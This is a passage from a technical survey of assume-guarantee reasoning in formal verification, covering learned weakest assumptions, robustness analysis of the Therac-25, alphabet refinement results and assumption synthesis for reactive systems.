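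Mues (2016), in *GSOC 2016 Final Project Summary*, reports using interpolation, a way of extracting simpler conditions from a solver's proofs, to speed up the learning. PSYCO can then explore interfaces in reasonable time up to a depth determined by a separate symbolic search. The resulting guarantee covers call sequences up to that depth. If a buffer overflows on the thousandth call and the search stops at depth 100, the learned interface may not reflect the overflow. An assumption can therefore be "weakest" only up to an assumed number of states for conformance testing, only for a given abstraction in JIST, or only up to a given depth in PSYCO.

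### Comparing A_w with the expected environment

Engineers who do not know the actual environment usually have an expected one in mind, such as an operator who follows the manual. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) compare a model E of this expected environment with A_w. They define the robustness of M as the set of traces that A_w allows but E does not perform. These are the deviations from expected behaviour under which M still satisfies P.

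They count only traces that M can take part in, so they leave out the sink state θ of the automaton construction. Otherwise, actions that M refuses would count as tolerated deviations. In the channel, A_w without its sink state allows only the repeating sequence *send*, *output*, *ack*. Input therefore tolerates no deviation from Output by this measure, even though Output′ also satisfies A_w.

The set of tolerated traces may be infinite, so the method sorts them into finitely many groups. It treats E as a property and looks for the ways in which A_w can violate it. Traces belong to the same group if they leave E from the same state and by the same action, and the shortest trace represents the group. Suppose that the environment of Writer and Mutex is expected to acquire the mutex, enter its critical section, leave and release the mutex, over and over. Comparison with A_w gives two groups:

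- ⟨E.acquire, E.release⟩, in which the environment releases the mutex without having entered;
- ⟨E.acquire, E.enterCS, E.exitCS, E.enterCS⟩, in which it enters again before releasing the mutex.

If the learned assumption is safe but too strict, this comparison misses some tolerated deviations, though every deviation it reports is harmless. If the assumption has not passed an exact safety check, the comparison may report harmful deviations as tolerated.

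Zhang and colleagues apply the method to a radiation therapy machine modelled on the Therac-25, whose design flaw caused overdoses and several deaths. The operator selects X-ray (X) or electron beam (E), confirms with Enter and fires with B. The X-ray beam delivers about 100 times the current of the electron beam, so a part called the spreader must be in place whenever the machine fires it. An operator who follows these steps never violates this property.

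An operator who selects X-ray by mistake and then corrects it performs ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩. If the machine is still switching modes when the operator presses B, it fires an X-ray beam with the spreader out of place. The switch often finishes in time, but it is an internal action that the operator cannot observe, so the weakest assumption forbids the whole sequence.

In a redesigned machine, B has no effect until the switch is complete. Zhang and colleagues compare the weakest assumptions of the two designs and list the traces that only the new one tolerates, including the corrected mistake. An ordinary check of the new design could confirm that it is safe for every operator, but if the design failed the check because of some other mistake, the designer would not learn whether this one had been fixed.

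### Safe environmental envelopes

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes deviations as transitions added to the environment model. This shows an engineer where the environment may depart from the model, for instance by pressing a key again in a particular state. The method produces maximal sets of added transitions, called envelopes. The system is safe under each set, but adding any further transition would make the system unsafe or break a constraint the engineer placed on the environment.

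Their running example has an environment that performs *a* and then *b*. Number its states 0, 1 and 2, with *a* leading from 0 to 1 and *b* from 1 to 2. The controller blocks *b*, and the property allows at most two *a* actions and no *b*. Extra *b* transitions are harmless because the controller blocks them. For extra *a* transitions there are three maximal choices:

- from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2;
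- from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 1;
- from 2 to each of the three states.

With either of the first two choices, the environment can perform *a* twice and then gets stuck. Combining them creates a loop between states 1 and 2, which allows any number of *a* actions. The last choice is safe only because the environment never reaches state 2, so the choice adds no behaviour.

In terms of traces, the only answer is that *a* may occur at most twice. Several envelopes arise because the environment can take an added transition every time it reaches the transition's source state, and the model does not record how often *a* has already occurred. A_w can have extra states to count these occurrences.

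Trying every set of transitions is impractical, since even this example has 18 possible transitions and therefore 2^18 (262,144) sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead reduce the problem to controller synthesis. Their case studies include an electronic voting machine, a fare collection protocol, a medical pump and the Therac-25. They find that the Therac-25 tolerates a nurse who repeatedly presses Enter or the up arrow after choosing a mode. Both the Therac-25 and an earlier machine, the Therac-20, are safe if the nurse follows the normal steps, but the Therac-25 tolerates strictly fewer deviations from them, and the difference exposes its software bug. With the bug fixed, the two machines are equally robust.

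More recent work uses the same measure to improve designs. Zhang's doctoral thesis proposal, *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* (2024), continues the line of research begun in 2020. The project page of the same name describes "behavioral robustification", a technique for making a system tolerate more deviations.

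## Smaller assumptions, other proof rules and measured cost

L* works toward A_w and can stop before reaching it, but it may run out of time or memory first. Engineers who only want to verify M1 || M2 do not need the weakest assumption, so researchers have looked for ways to find a smaller one sooner. Most of these methods do not guarantee the weakest assumption, so the one they find may reject other environments in which M1 would be safe.

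### Fewer interface actions

The procedure described so far learns an assumption over the full interface alphabet, even if most of its actions are irrelevant to the property. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the waste with a server and two identical clients. Each client requests a shared resource, which the server grants or denies. A client that gets the resource uses it and then cancels its reservation. The property is that the clients never hold the resource at the same time.

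With the clients as M1 and the server as M2, the interface has eight actions: *request*, *grant*, *deny* and *cancel* for each client. Over all eight actions, L* learns an assumption with eight states. But the property mentions only the four grant and cancel actions, and over those L* learns an assumption with three states, which are enough to record whether the resource is free, held by client 1 or held by client 2.

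In *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou had used this example when they connected L* to SPIN, a widely used model checker. They chose the smaller alphabet by hand. In their main case study, a resource arbiter for a spacecraft, learning with such an alphabet used far less memory than checking the whole system.

Removing actions from the alphabet can only make the weakest assumption stronger. Suppose we also leave out client 2's *cancel*. The assumption then no longer records whether client 2 has given the resource back, so it has to forbid every grant to client 1 that follows a grant to client 2. The real server violates this assumption without doing any harm.

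If L* finds an assumption over a reduced alphabet that passes both premises, the proof is valid, because the two-premise rule is sound for any assumption. A reported violation, however, may be false. In the example, the server has the trace

⟨client2.request, client2.grant, client2.cancel, client1.request, client1.grant⟩

With only three actions visible, this shrinks to ⟨client2.grant, client1.grant⟩. The clients can follow the shorter trace into a violation by the run

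⟨client1.request, client2.request, client2.grant, client1.grant⟩

in which client 2 has not cancelled yet. The full trace rules this run out.

Alphabet refinement starts with a small alphabet and uses such false violations to enlarge it:

1. Start with the interface actions that the property mentions.
2. Run the L* procedure. If it proves the property, stop.
3. If it reports a violation, replay the trace of M2 on M1 with the full interface visible. If M1 still violates P, the violation is real, so stop.
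4. Otherwise, compare the trace of M2 with the run of M1, add some of the actions on which they differ, and return to step 2.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried three heuristics for step 4. The first adds every action that occurs in only one of the two sequences, which in the example is only the missing *client2.cancel*. The second scans both sequences from the front and adds the first pair of actions that do not match, which are the two requests. The third scans from the back and adds *client1.request*. Neither scan adds *client2.cancel* in this round, but scanning from the back did slightly better than the other two heuristics on the benchmarks. Every round adds at least one action, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of actions in the interface.

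Chaki and Strichman developed a similar method independently. Theirs computes the smallest alphabet that excludes all the false violations found so far, which is an NP-hard problem. The heuristics are much cheaper but may add more actions than necessary. (The choice of alphabet also matters when an assumption serves as a runtime monitor, as a later section explains.)

### What alphabet refinement saved

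Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the effect on the K9 rover executive and three other systems that can grow with a parameter k:

- *Gas Station* has an operator, two pumps and k customers. The operator must give correct change for the pump that the customer used.
- *Chiron* is a graphical user interface in which a dispatcher passes events to k "artists". Property 1 requires the dispatcher to notify the artists of one event before it receives the next. Property 2 requires it to notify them only of events that it has received.
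- *MER* is part of the flight software of the Mars Exploration Rovers, with k users who compete for resources. Communication and driving must not happen at the same time.

Each system was split into two parts, and each run was limited to 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory. The table shows selected results for the backward scan heuristic. "States" is the number of states in the largest assumption that L* reached.

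| System | k | Full alphabet: states | MB | Seconds | Refined alphabet: states | MB | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Station | 3 | 177 | 4.34 | over limit | 8 | 3.29 | 2.70 |
| Gas Station | 5 | 53 | 263.38 | over limit | 8 | 248.17 | 183.70 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 4 | 39 | 27.10 | 28.00 | 38 | 44.20 | 154.00 |
| Chiron, property 1 | 5 | 111 | 569.24 | 607.72 | 110 | over limit | stopped at 300 |
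| Chiron, property 2 | 5 | 122 | 131.49 | 246.84 | 3 | 163.85 | 18.08 |
| MER | 3 | 377 | 158.97 | over limit | 8 | 10.56 | 11.86 |
| MER | 4 | 38 | 391.24 | over limit | 10 | 514.41 | 1,193.53 |
| Rover executive | – | 11 | 2.65 | 1.82 | 4 | 2.37 | 2.53 |

Alphabet refinement made the assumption smaller in all 15 cases and reduced memory use in 10 of them. On Gas Station and the larger MER models, L* finished only with refinement. For property 1 of Chiron, however, refinement removed only one state from the assumption and slowed the search, because L* restarts whenever the alphabet changes. With five artists, L* with refinement ran out of memory on a problem it solved with the full alphabet.

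### Automata between M2 and A_w

Instead of reducing the alphabet, one can change the learner's target. The two premises require A to allow every trace of M2 (restricted to Σ) and to forbid every bad trace, meaning one that can lead M1 to violate P. An automaton that does both separates M2 from the bad traces. The most permissive such automaton, A_w, forbids only the bad traces, and the strictest allows only the traces of M2. Either may have many more states than some automaton between them.

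The channel with Output′ is an example. In the earlier run, L* made four conjectures and finished with A_w, which has four states. But this automaton also satisfies both premises:

| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | send to 1; ack to 0 |
| 1 | send to 1; output to 0 |

L* did not find the smaller assumption because the teacher answers every membership query according to A_w. The trace ⟨ack, output⟩ is safe, so L* has to build an assumption that allows it. But Output′ never starts with *ack*, so an assumption used in a proof about Output′ can either allow or forbid this trace.

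Gupta, McMillan and Fu (2007), in *Automated Assumption Generation for Compositional Verification*, use a SAT solver to search for a separating automaton with as few states as possible. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification*, adapt L* to the same goal. Their teacher answers "yes" for traces of M2, "no" for bad traces and "don't care" for all others. The learner can use the "don't care" traces to merge states that L* would have to keep apart.

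A smaller assumption is harder to find because finding the smallest deterministic automaton that fits a partial set of answers is NP-hard. L* needs only polynomially many queries because the answers determine one target language. A minimal separating automaton is also specific to one M2.

### Merging the states of M2

We can also build A by starting from M2 and removing detail. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou merge states of M2, much as the may abstraction in the previous section does for a component. Merging never removes a trace, so A allows everything that M2 does. Premise 2 therefore holds by construction, and only premise 1 needs checking.

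For the channel with Output, the method takes two rounds:

1. Merge all three states of Output into one. The resulting assumption allows *send*, *output* and *ack* in any order. Premise 1 fails, because the environment may start with *output*.
2. Replay this trace on Output. Output cannot perform it, so the counterexample is false and the merger was too coarse. Split the merged state into the one state of Output that can perform *output* and the two that cannot. Premise 1 now holds.

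If Output had been able to follow the trace, the violation would have been real. Every false counterexample splits a state of A, and M2 has finitely many states, so the method terminates. In the worst case, A becomes M2 itself and the method saves nothing.

The assumptions need not be deterministic, so they can be exponentially smaller than those L* learns. Bobaru and colleagues also combined the method with alphabet refinement and reported performance similar to or better than that of L*.

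In the channel example, the saving that Bobaru and colleagues report for Output, two fewer states and two fewer rounds than L*, actually fits Output′. L* needed four conjectures and four states for Output′, while merging the states of Output′ gives the two-state automaton above after two rounds. For Output, the published run of L* described earlier also stopped after two conjectures with a two-state assumption.

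### Interfaces made of variables

In hardware designs and many modelling languages, components interact by reading each other's variables rather than by performing named actions together. Each combination of values then counts as one letter of the alphabet. An interface with 20 Boolean variables has over a million letters, and the L* table needs a row for each pair of state and letter.

In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur avoid listing the letters. Their tool stores the table, the assumptions and the counterexamples as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent Boolean formulas. The tool is built on the model checker NuSMV and extends an earlier version that required the user to split the system into components.

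The user sets the number of parts, and the new tool chooses the split. It aims to give the parts similar numbers of variables and to minimize the number of variables that one part controls and another reads. It links each variable to all the variables whose values depend on it, then passes this network to the partitioning program hMETIS. It tries six degrees of allowed imbalance and keeps the split whose largest part, counting the interface variables, has the fewest variables.

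Nam and Alur also add a shortcut to L*. When an assumption is too weak, L* normally refines it by adding states. Their tool first deletes the transitions that lead to the violation and tests the stricter assumption. If the proof still fails, the tool restores the transitions and lets L* continue. On msi1, a model with 45 variables, the learner produced too many states without this shortcut, but with it the tool found two assumptions of two states each in 0.3 seconds.

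The next table compares the tool with NuSMV's own check of the whole system. The time limit was two hours.

| Model | Variables | Parts | Learning (seconds) | Whole system (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| msi1 | 45 | 2 | 0.3 | 157 |
| msi3 | 70 | 2 | 31.9 | over limit |
| guidance2 | 122 | 4 | 6.6 | over limit |
| robot1 | 92 | 2 | 283 | 654 |
| syncarb4 | 21 | 2 | 332 | 0.1 |
| barrel2 | 60 | – | over limit | 4,886 |

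Learning was better on 10 of 14 models, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. On syncarb4 it was more than 3,000 times slower, because each of the two assumptions grew to 131 states.

These results probably overstate how well the method performs. One of the six families of models was artificial, and Nam and Alur knew in advance that it had small assumptions. Performance also depends heavily on the number of parts into which a model is split. The model simple4 took 1,526 seconds with two parts, 1.8 with three and 0.7 with four, while robot1 finished with two parts but not with three or four. Nam and Alur found no rule for predicting the best number. For the models on which they varied it, they used the best number in the comparison with NuSMV and did not count the time an engineer would spend finding it.

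### Symmetric and circular rules

The two-premise rule uses an assumption about M2 but none about M1. Barringer and colleagues show that the obvious rule with an assumption for each component, where the guarantee of one discharges the assumption of the other, is unsound.

Let P require the actions *a* and *b* to alternate, starting with *a*. M1 and M2 are identical, and in each round both perform *a* and *b* once, in either order. Each component satisfies P in any environment that satisfies P, but M1 || M2 can violate P by starting with *b*. Each component's guarantee of P therefore can't be used to discharge the other's assumption of P. Each proof excludes the violation by assuming that the other component will not take part in it, but both components can.

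A third premise closes the gap. In the form that Păsăreanu and colleagues use, the rule is:

1. ⟨A1⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A2⟩ M2 ⟨P⟩
3. Every trace that both A1 and A2 forbid satisfies P.

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨P⟩

In the example, both assumptions forbid ⟨b⟩, which violates P, so premise 3 fails. The rule is sound because any trace of the whole system that violates P also leads each component into a violation. By premises 1 and 2, both assumptions must forbid that trace, but by premise 3, a trace that both forbid cannot violate P.

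The proof that the rule is complete uses weakest assumptions. If A1 and A2 are the weakest assumptions of the two components and both forbid a trace that violates P, then each component has an execution that follows the trace to the violation, and the two executions combine into a violation by the whole system. A tool can therefore run L* once for each component, and it will reach a verdict by the time both runs have learned the weakest assumptions, if not sooner. The rule extends to any number of components.

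There is also a rule in which M1 appears twice, which goes back to Grumberg and Long:

1. ⟨A1⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A2⟩ M2 ⟨A1⟩
3. ⟨true⟩ M1 ⟨A2⟩

This rule lets M2 rely on something M1 does, which the two-premise rule does not permit. The argument is a chain that starts from premise 3, which assumes nothing, and works back to premise 1, although Păsăreanu and colleagues call the rule circular.

Circular reasoning can be sound if it proceeds step by step. M1 must keep its guarantee G1 up to step k whenever M2 has kept its guarantee G2 up to step k − 1, and vice versa. Neither component can then be the first to break its guarantee, so by induction neither ever does. In the example with *a* and *b*, M1 fails this test at the first step, because nothing before that step prevents it from performing *b*.

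To automate such a rule, a tool has to find both guarantees at once. A false counterexample may mean that one guarantee is too strict or that the other is too loose. The tool can record these two possibilities as a constraint and ask a SAT solver for the smallest pair of automata that satisfies all the constraints so far.

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound And Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves the result stated in its title. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that this result does not cover their rules, which use additional assumptions that appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. A sound but incomplete rule is still usable, but the tool may end without a verdict.

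### Repairing a component

All the methods above stop when they find a real violation. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, by Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2020), instead changes M2 and continues. The method applies to simple C-like programs that exchange messages, so a violation may depend on the data as well as the order of actions.

If it does, the tool uses abduction to look for a condition that excludes the violation, and adds any such condition to M2. An earlier section used the same technique to find specifications for unknown procedures. For example, if M2 supplied the input y to the small program in that section, and the program started with x = 7, the missing condition would be y ≤ 3. If no condition on the data helps, the tool removes the faulty trace from M2, and possibly similar traces too. It then resumes the proof with the modified component.

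The weakest assumption A_w of such a program may not be a regular language, and L* could then never finish learning it. The tool therefore uses the behaviour of M2 as the learning target instead of A_w.

As with assumptions that block the component, an engineer still has to check that the repaired M2 does its job.

### Larger systems

Most systems have more than two components. To apply the two-premise rule to M1, …, Mn, a tool can treat M2 || … || Mn as a single environment and learn an assumption A1 about it. The tool then repeats the step with A1 as the property, M2 as the component and M3 || … || Mn as the environment, and so on.

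Păsăreanu and colleagues compared this recursive method with checking the whole system. They also tried the symmetric rule and the rule that uses M1 twice. Learning used alphabet refinement in all the results below. Each cell gives memory in megabytes, then time in seconds.

| System | k | Whole system | Two-premise rule | Symmetric rule | Rule with M1 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Station | 5 | 6.33; 0.78 | 5.34; 46.90 | 52.10; over limit | 5.77; 58.74 |
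| Chiron, property 1 | 5 | 13.39; 1.20 | 7.82; 6.56 | 28.38; 249.3 | 7.77; 7.14 |
| Chiron, property 2 | 5 | 15.70; 1.53 | 32.03; over limit | 20.90; 57.94 | 32.07; over limit |
| MER | 4 | 14.29; 1.46 | 9.61; 13.68 | 9.61; 9.72 | 9.60; 10.64 |
| MER | 5 | 14.24; 27.73 | 19.03; 35.23 | 19.03; 22.74 | 19.03; 27.56 |
| MER | 6 | over limit; stopped at 600 | 47.09; 91.82 | 47.01; 47.90 | 47.09; 79.17 |

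(The memory figure for the whole MER system with five users may be a misprint. It is slightly lower than the figure for four users, although the time rose nineteenfold.)

Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that learning with alphabet refinement scales better than checking the whole system. The trend in memory use supports this conclusion for Gas Station, MER and property 1 of Chiron, where the two-premise rule used more memory than the whole-system check on the smallest versions and less on the largest.

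But across the 16 problems used to compare them, learning solved only one that the whole-system check could not, MER with six users. It failed on three that the whole-system check solved in under two seconds each. Whenever the whole-system check finished, it was also faster than the two-premise rule. The symmetric rule solved those three problems, though its assumption doubled with each additional artist, from 8 states to 64. In MER, each additional user added only two states to the assumption, which grew from 6 to 14, and this is why learning eventually outperformed the whole-system check.

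The choice of components also had a large effect. For MER with four users, splitting the system into two parts took 514 MB and 1,194 seconds, whereas the recursive method took under 10 MB and 14 seconds. For property 2 of Chiron with five artists, however, a two-part split needed three states and 18 seconds, while the recursive method ran out of time. Both two-part splits used at least ten times as much memory as checking the whole system. One likely reason is that a component on its own can reach many states that the other components would prevent.

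The recursive method also needed a good component order. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose it offline by generating the possible orders and picking the one with the smallest interfaces. Larger systems had too many possible orders, so they sometimes reused the best order from a smaller version of the system.

### Trying every decomposition

Before these experiments, Lamport (1997) argued in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* that the underlying mathematics shows compositional reasoning to be of little use. He was discussing how to write specifications and proofs, so his argument does not settle whether a model checker can save memory by working on one component at a time.

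Measuring this fairly requires testing more than one split, because a tool may fail on a bad split where another would have worked, and an experimenter who knows the system may choose a split that an ordinary user would not find. In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every way to divide each system they studied into two parts. A system with ten modules has 1,022 such divisions, counting separately which part plays M1. They used learned assumptions and two verifiers, LTSA and FLAVERS, and then increased the number of repeated tasks in each system to see how the divisions scaled.

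They found only a few cases in which assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than a whole-system check could, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. They call the results discouraging. The same study forms part of Cobleigh's doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, which also presents the learning algorithm. Cobleigh is one of the method's inventors and also co-wrote the more optimistic paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues in the same year.

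The two papers' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If every additional task multiplies the number of states by ten, a method that needs a thousand times less memory can handle only three more tasks. A method can therefore use several orders of magnitude less memory and still handle systems that are "only a few sizes larger". The MER results fit this pattern, since learning reached six users and the whole-system check five.

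Păsăreanu and colleagues respond to the first version of the study, from 2006, which covered four properties of Gas Station and nine of Chiron. They say that learning did better than the whole-system check on most of those properties, often with a single-state assumption, and that they deliberately chose harder properties for their own experiments. They also note that the 2006 experiments used the two-premise rule without alphabet refinement. The study considered only two-part divisions, so it doesn't show how well a recursive division into many components would do. On MER, recursive division reduced memory use from 514 MB to 10 MB.

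None of these replies removes the main practical problem, which is that a user with a large system has to pick a division without knowing which will work. The study could try every division because its systems were small. The savings also depend on how detailed the models are. Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou report that learning saved more on design models in LTSA than on the corresponding Java code, where the added detail enlarges the state space and may hide the gains.

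### Choosing components automatically

More recent work treats the choice of components as the main problem. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) decomposes a system into small components, then groups these into larger ones for verification. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so heuristics select a few promising ones and the tool runs them in parallel. The user does not need to know the best grouping in advance, but the parallel runs use more processors.

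They built the method into a model checker for TLA+, Lamport's specification language, and tested it on distributed protocols. They describe its performance as competitive with that of TLC, the language's standard whole-system checker. This is a more modest claim than a general advantage, but the comparison is more realistic than one where an expert chooses how to split the system, because the tool had to find the components itself.

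*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies decomposition to proofs that rely on an invariant instead of exploring states one by one. The earlier proofs about loops also used an invariant, but here it becomes complicated because it must remain true after every step of every component. For the server and its clients, it has to relate the server's record of who holds the resource to the state of every client.

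The 2025 method gives each component a contract (an assumption and a guarantee) and looks for a separate invariant showing that the component meets it. Each local invariant only has to remain true through the steps of its own component, and together the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. In two case studies, this was faster than searching for a global invariant. The local invariants also describe what each component contributes to safety, which helps an engineer who later has to replace a component.

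## Liveness and synthesis: when there is no single weakest assumption

The assumptions in the earlier sections limit what the environment may do but never require it to do anything. This is enough for safety properties, for which a fixed component has a unique weakest assumption. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and a component often cannot ensure this without help from its environment.

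In the channel example, replace Order with the property that an *output* eventually follows every *input*. Suppose the environment acknowledges every *send* but never delivers anything. The property fails, but no finite trace shows it, because an *output* might still come. If we consider only environments that never stop, Input satisfies the property in exactly those that perform *output* infinitely often. (As before, traces that Input refuses to follow do not count.)

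This weakest assumption is still unique. For a given component, it consists of all infinite sequences of interface actions under which every run of the component satisfies the property. But a safety LTS cannot express "infinitely often", because every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies it. A Büchi automaton can express it by marking some states and accepting an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence visits marked states infinitely often.

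*LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* (2019) defines two basic forms of assumption about infinite behaviour. A fairness assumption requires a condition on the environment's signals to hold infinitely often, while a stability assumption requires it to hold at every step from some point on.

### Learning assumptions about infinite sequences

L* learns sets of finite sequences, so it cannot learn such an assumption directly. Farzan, Chen and colleagues (2008) overcame this limitation in *Extending Automated Compositional Verification to the Full Class of Omega-Regular Languages*. Omega-regular languages are the sets of infinite sequences that Büchi automata can recognise, and they cover safety properties, liveness properties and combinations of the two.

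Their method relies on looping sequences, which consist of a finite beginning u followed by a finite block v repeated forever. The finite string u$v describes such a sequence completely. Two omega-regular languages that contain the same looping sequences are equal, and the strings u$v for the looping sequences in an omega-regular language form a regular language. L* can learn that regular language, and the tool then converts the result into a Büchi automaton.

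For the channel, a membership query might consist of the string with an empty beginning and the block ⟨send, ack⟩. The teacher checks Input in an environment that repeats this block forever and answers "no". For the block ⟨send, output, ack⟩, it answers "yes".

The automaton for the strings u$v can have exponentially more states than a Büchi automaton for the same assumption. One infinite sequence also has many descriptions, and L* has to learn that they all get the same answer. For example, an empty beginning with the block ⟨a, b⟩ gives the same sequence as the beginning ⟨a⟩ with the block ⟨b, a⟩.

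### Components that do not exist yet

When the component has not been built yet, the weakest assumption is no longer unique. In reactive synthesis, a tool takes a specification of how a component's outputs must relate to its inputs and tries to construct a component that satisfies it for every possible input. If no such component exists, the specification is unrealizable, often because an assumption about the environment is missing. We then look for a sufficient assumption, which is a ψ such that some component satisfies "ψ implies φ", where φ is the original specification.

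We can picture synthesis as a game in which the component and the environment take turns to move. Here is a small one:

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | component | to Left; to Right |
| Left | environment | to Start; to Bad |
| Right | environment | to Start; to Bad |

The component must keep the game from reaching Bad, but it cannot do this on its own because the environment can move to Bad from both Left and Right. Forbidding either one of these moves is enough, since the component can then always go to the side where the move is forbidden. This gives two sufficient assumptions, and neither is weaker than the other.

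A unique weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of these allows, so it could only require that the environment avoid one of the two moves or the other. The component does not know which one. If the component goes left, the environment can move to Bad at once without violating the assumption, so the assumption is not sufficient.

The property here is a safety property, so liveness is not the cause. Each finished component has a weakest assumption, but it differs between components. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) compares strategies in this way, by checking whether one succeeds on every input where another does.

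Liveness specifications can also lack a single weakest assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a specification that requires the output *out* to stay high until the input *in1* arrives, or to stay low until the input *in2* arrives. Assuming that *in1* eventually arrives is sufficient, and so is assuming that *in2* does. Assuming only that one or the other arrives is not sufficient, because the component has to set *out* before it knows which will arrive.

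### Assumptions that the component can break

Some sufficient assumptions are useless because the component can make them false. Suppose the specification requires *out* to stay high until the input *in* arrives, and *in* to arrive eventually. The natural assumption is that *in* eventually arrives, but assuming that *out* is high at some point is also sufficient. A component can then keep *out* low forever, which makes the assumption false and the implication from assumption to specification true, so the component never has to do what the specification asks.

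The assumption *false* has the same defect in an extreme form. In the two-premise rule, such assumptions would fail premise 2, since an environment that does not control *out* cannot guarantee that *out* will be high. In synthesis there may be no M2 to check, so the method has to exclude these assumptions in advance.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the assumption be realizable for the environment, meaning that the environment can satisfy it whatever the component does. The assumption may still mention outputs, as in "the environment answers every *out* with an *in*", which an environment can satisfy by itself.

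The same problem can arise in assumptions that engineers write by hand. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* calls a specification "non-well-separated" if a component can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. The paper's method computes strategies that show how this can happen and finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible.

### Forbidden moves

Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption in two steps, using only the game built from the specification. The first step finds the cooperative region, the set of all states from which the two sides could still satisfy the specification by working together. The assumption forbids every environment move that leaves this region. In the small game, it forbids both moves to Bad.

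This set of moves is larger than necessary if we only care about one component that starts in Start, but it leaves the designer free to choose between left and right. Another of their examples shows how a smaller set can restrict the designer. The output *out* must be high one step after every *in* and never high twice in a row. The component fails if the environment raises *in* while *out* is high. It would be enough to forbid this only when *out* is high in response to an earlier *in*, but the component would then have to avoid raising *out* at any other time, which the specification does not require. The computed assumption instead requires that *in* and *out* are never high together, for as long as the component has followed its own rules.

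The set of all moves that leave the cooperative region is the unique smallest set that works from every state in the region. Chatterjee and colleagues also state a version of this theorem for a single starting state, but the small game is a counterexample. If the component only has to succeed from Start, forbidding either one of the two moves to Bad is enough, and neither move could be part of a safe run, so two different sets of size one work. Uniqueness is guaranteed only if the component must be able to succeed from every state where success is still possible.

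### Fair moves

For liveness, forbidding moves can restrict the environment more than necessary. Suppose that in some state the environment can either move to a target that the component has to reach again and again, or send the component back to try once more. Forbidding the second move would work, but the environment can safely make it any number of times as long as it does not do so forever.

The second step of the method therefore puts fairness conditions on some of the environment's remaining moves. If the environment visits a state infinitely often, it must make each fair move from that state infinitely often.

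Ideally, we would make as few moves fair as possible, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether k fair moves are enough is NP-hard, even when the objective is simply to visit a target infinitely often. They translate 3-SAT into a game:

- For every literal (a variable or its negation) there is an environment state with one move to the target and one that misses it.
- For every variable, the component can choose between the states of its two literals.
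- For every clause, the component can choose among the states of its three literals.
- The environment decides which variable or clause to test.

Suppose the formula has n variables and we may make n moves fair. Each variable needs one fair move, and choosing that move gives the variable a truth value. The component can pass the test for a clause only if at least one of the clause's literals has a fair move to the target, that is, only if the clause is true. So n fair moves are enough exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

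The algorithm finds a locally minimal set of fairness conditions. It starts by assuming that every environment move is fair, then drops fairness conditions one at a time as long as the rest are sufficient. To test whether a set is sufficient, it treats the fair moves as random choices, because a random choice that recurs infinitely often produces every option infinitely often with probability 1. The test takes quadratic time when the objective is to visit a target infinitely often. The result may depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the moves and may contain more fair moves than necessary.

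Fairness is also hard to check in a running system. A monitor can report a forbidden move as soon as it happens, but it can't establish from a finite log that the environment has violated a fairness condition. An engineer has to either prove fairness from a model of the environment or replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns the condition into a safety assumption.

### Which assumption is best?

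Chatterjee and colleagues use a simplified version of a hardware specification they had struggled to analyse to illustrate how hard this is to say. The environment sends *request* and *cancel*, and the component sends *grant*. The component must eventually grant every request, at the next step or later. It must also keep *grant* low for one step after any *cancel* or *grant*. The environment can make it impossible to meet both requirements by sending *cancel* at every step.

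Here are four sufficient assumptions:

1. The environment never sends *cancel*.
2. *cancel* is low infinitely often.
3. After every request, starting from the next step, *cancel* is eventually low.
4. The same as 3, except that a *grant* releases the environment from this duty.

Assumption 1 would produce a component that ignores *cancel*. Assumption 2 constrains the environment even when nobody requests anything. The other two are better, but neither is the weakest. If we weaken assumption 3 so that the step of the request itself counts, it is no longer sufficient. Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the two versions.

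The algorithm's assumption allows everything assumptions 1 and 2 allow, but it is not the weakest either. It is an automaton, which the algorithm's inventors could not express as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual language for such specifications. It was good enough to synthesise a component, but a designer would find it hard to judge whether a real environment satisfies it.

### Repairing a specification from counterstrategies

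Other work looks for assumptions that people can read. It uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which both the assumptions and the guarantees consist of conditions on the initial state, conditions on each step and the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Synthesis takes much less computation for GR(1) than for full LTL, and the fragment can still specify many hardware controllers.

If a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, a tool can compute a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment can make every possible component violate the specification. The repair procedure adds an assumption that excludes this plan and checks realizability again. If the specification is still unrealizable, the procedure computes a new counterstrategy and excludes that one too, repeating as needed.

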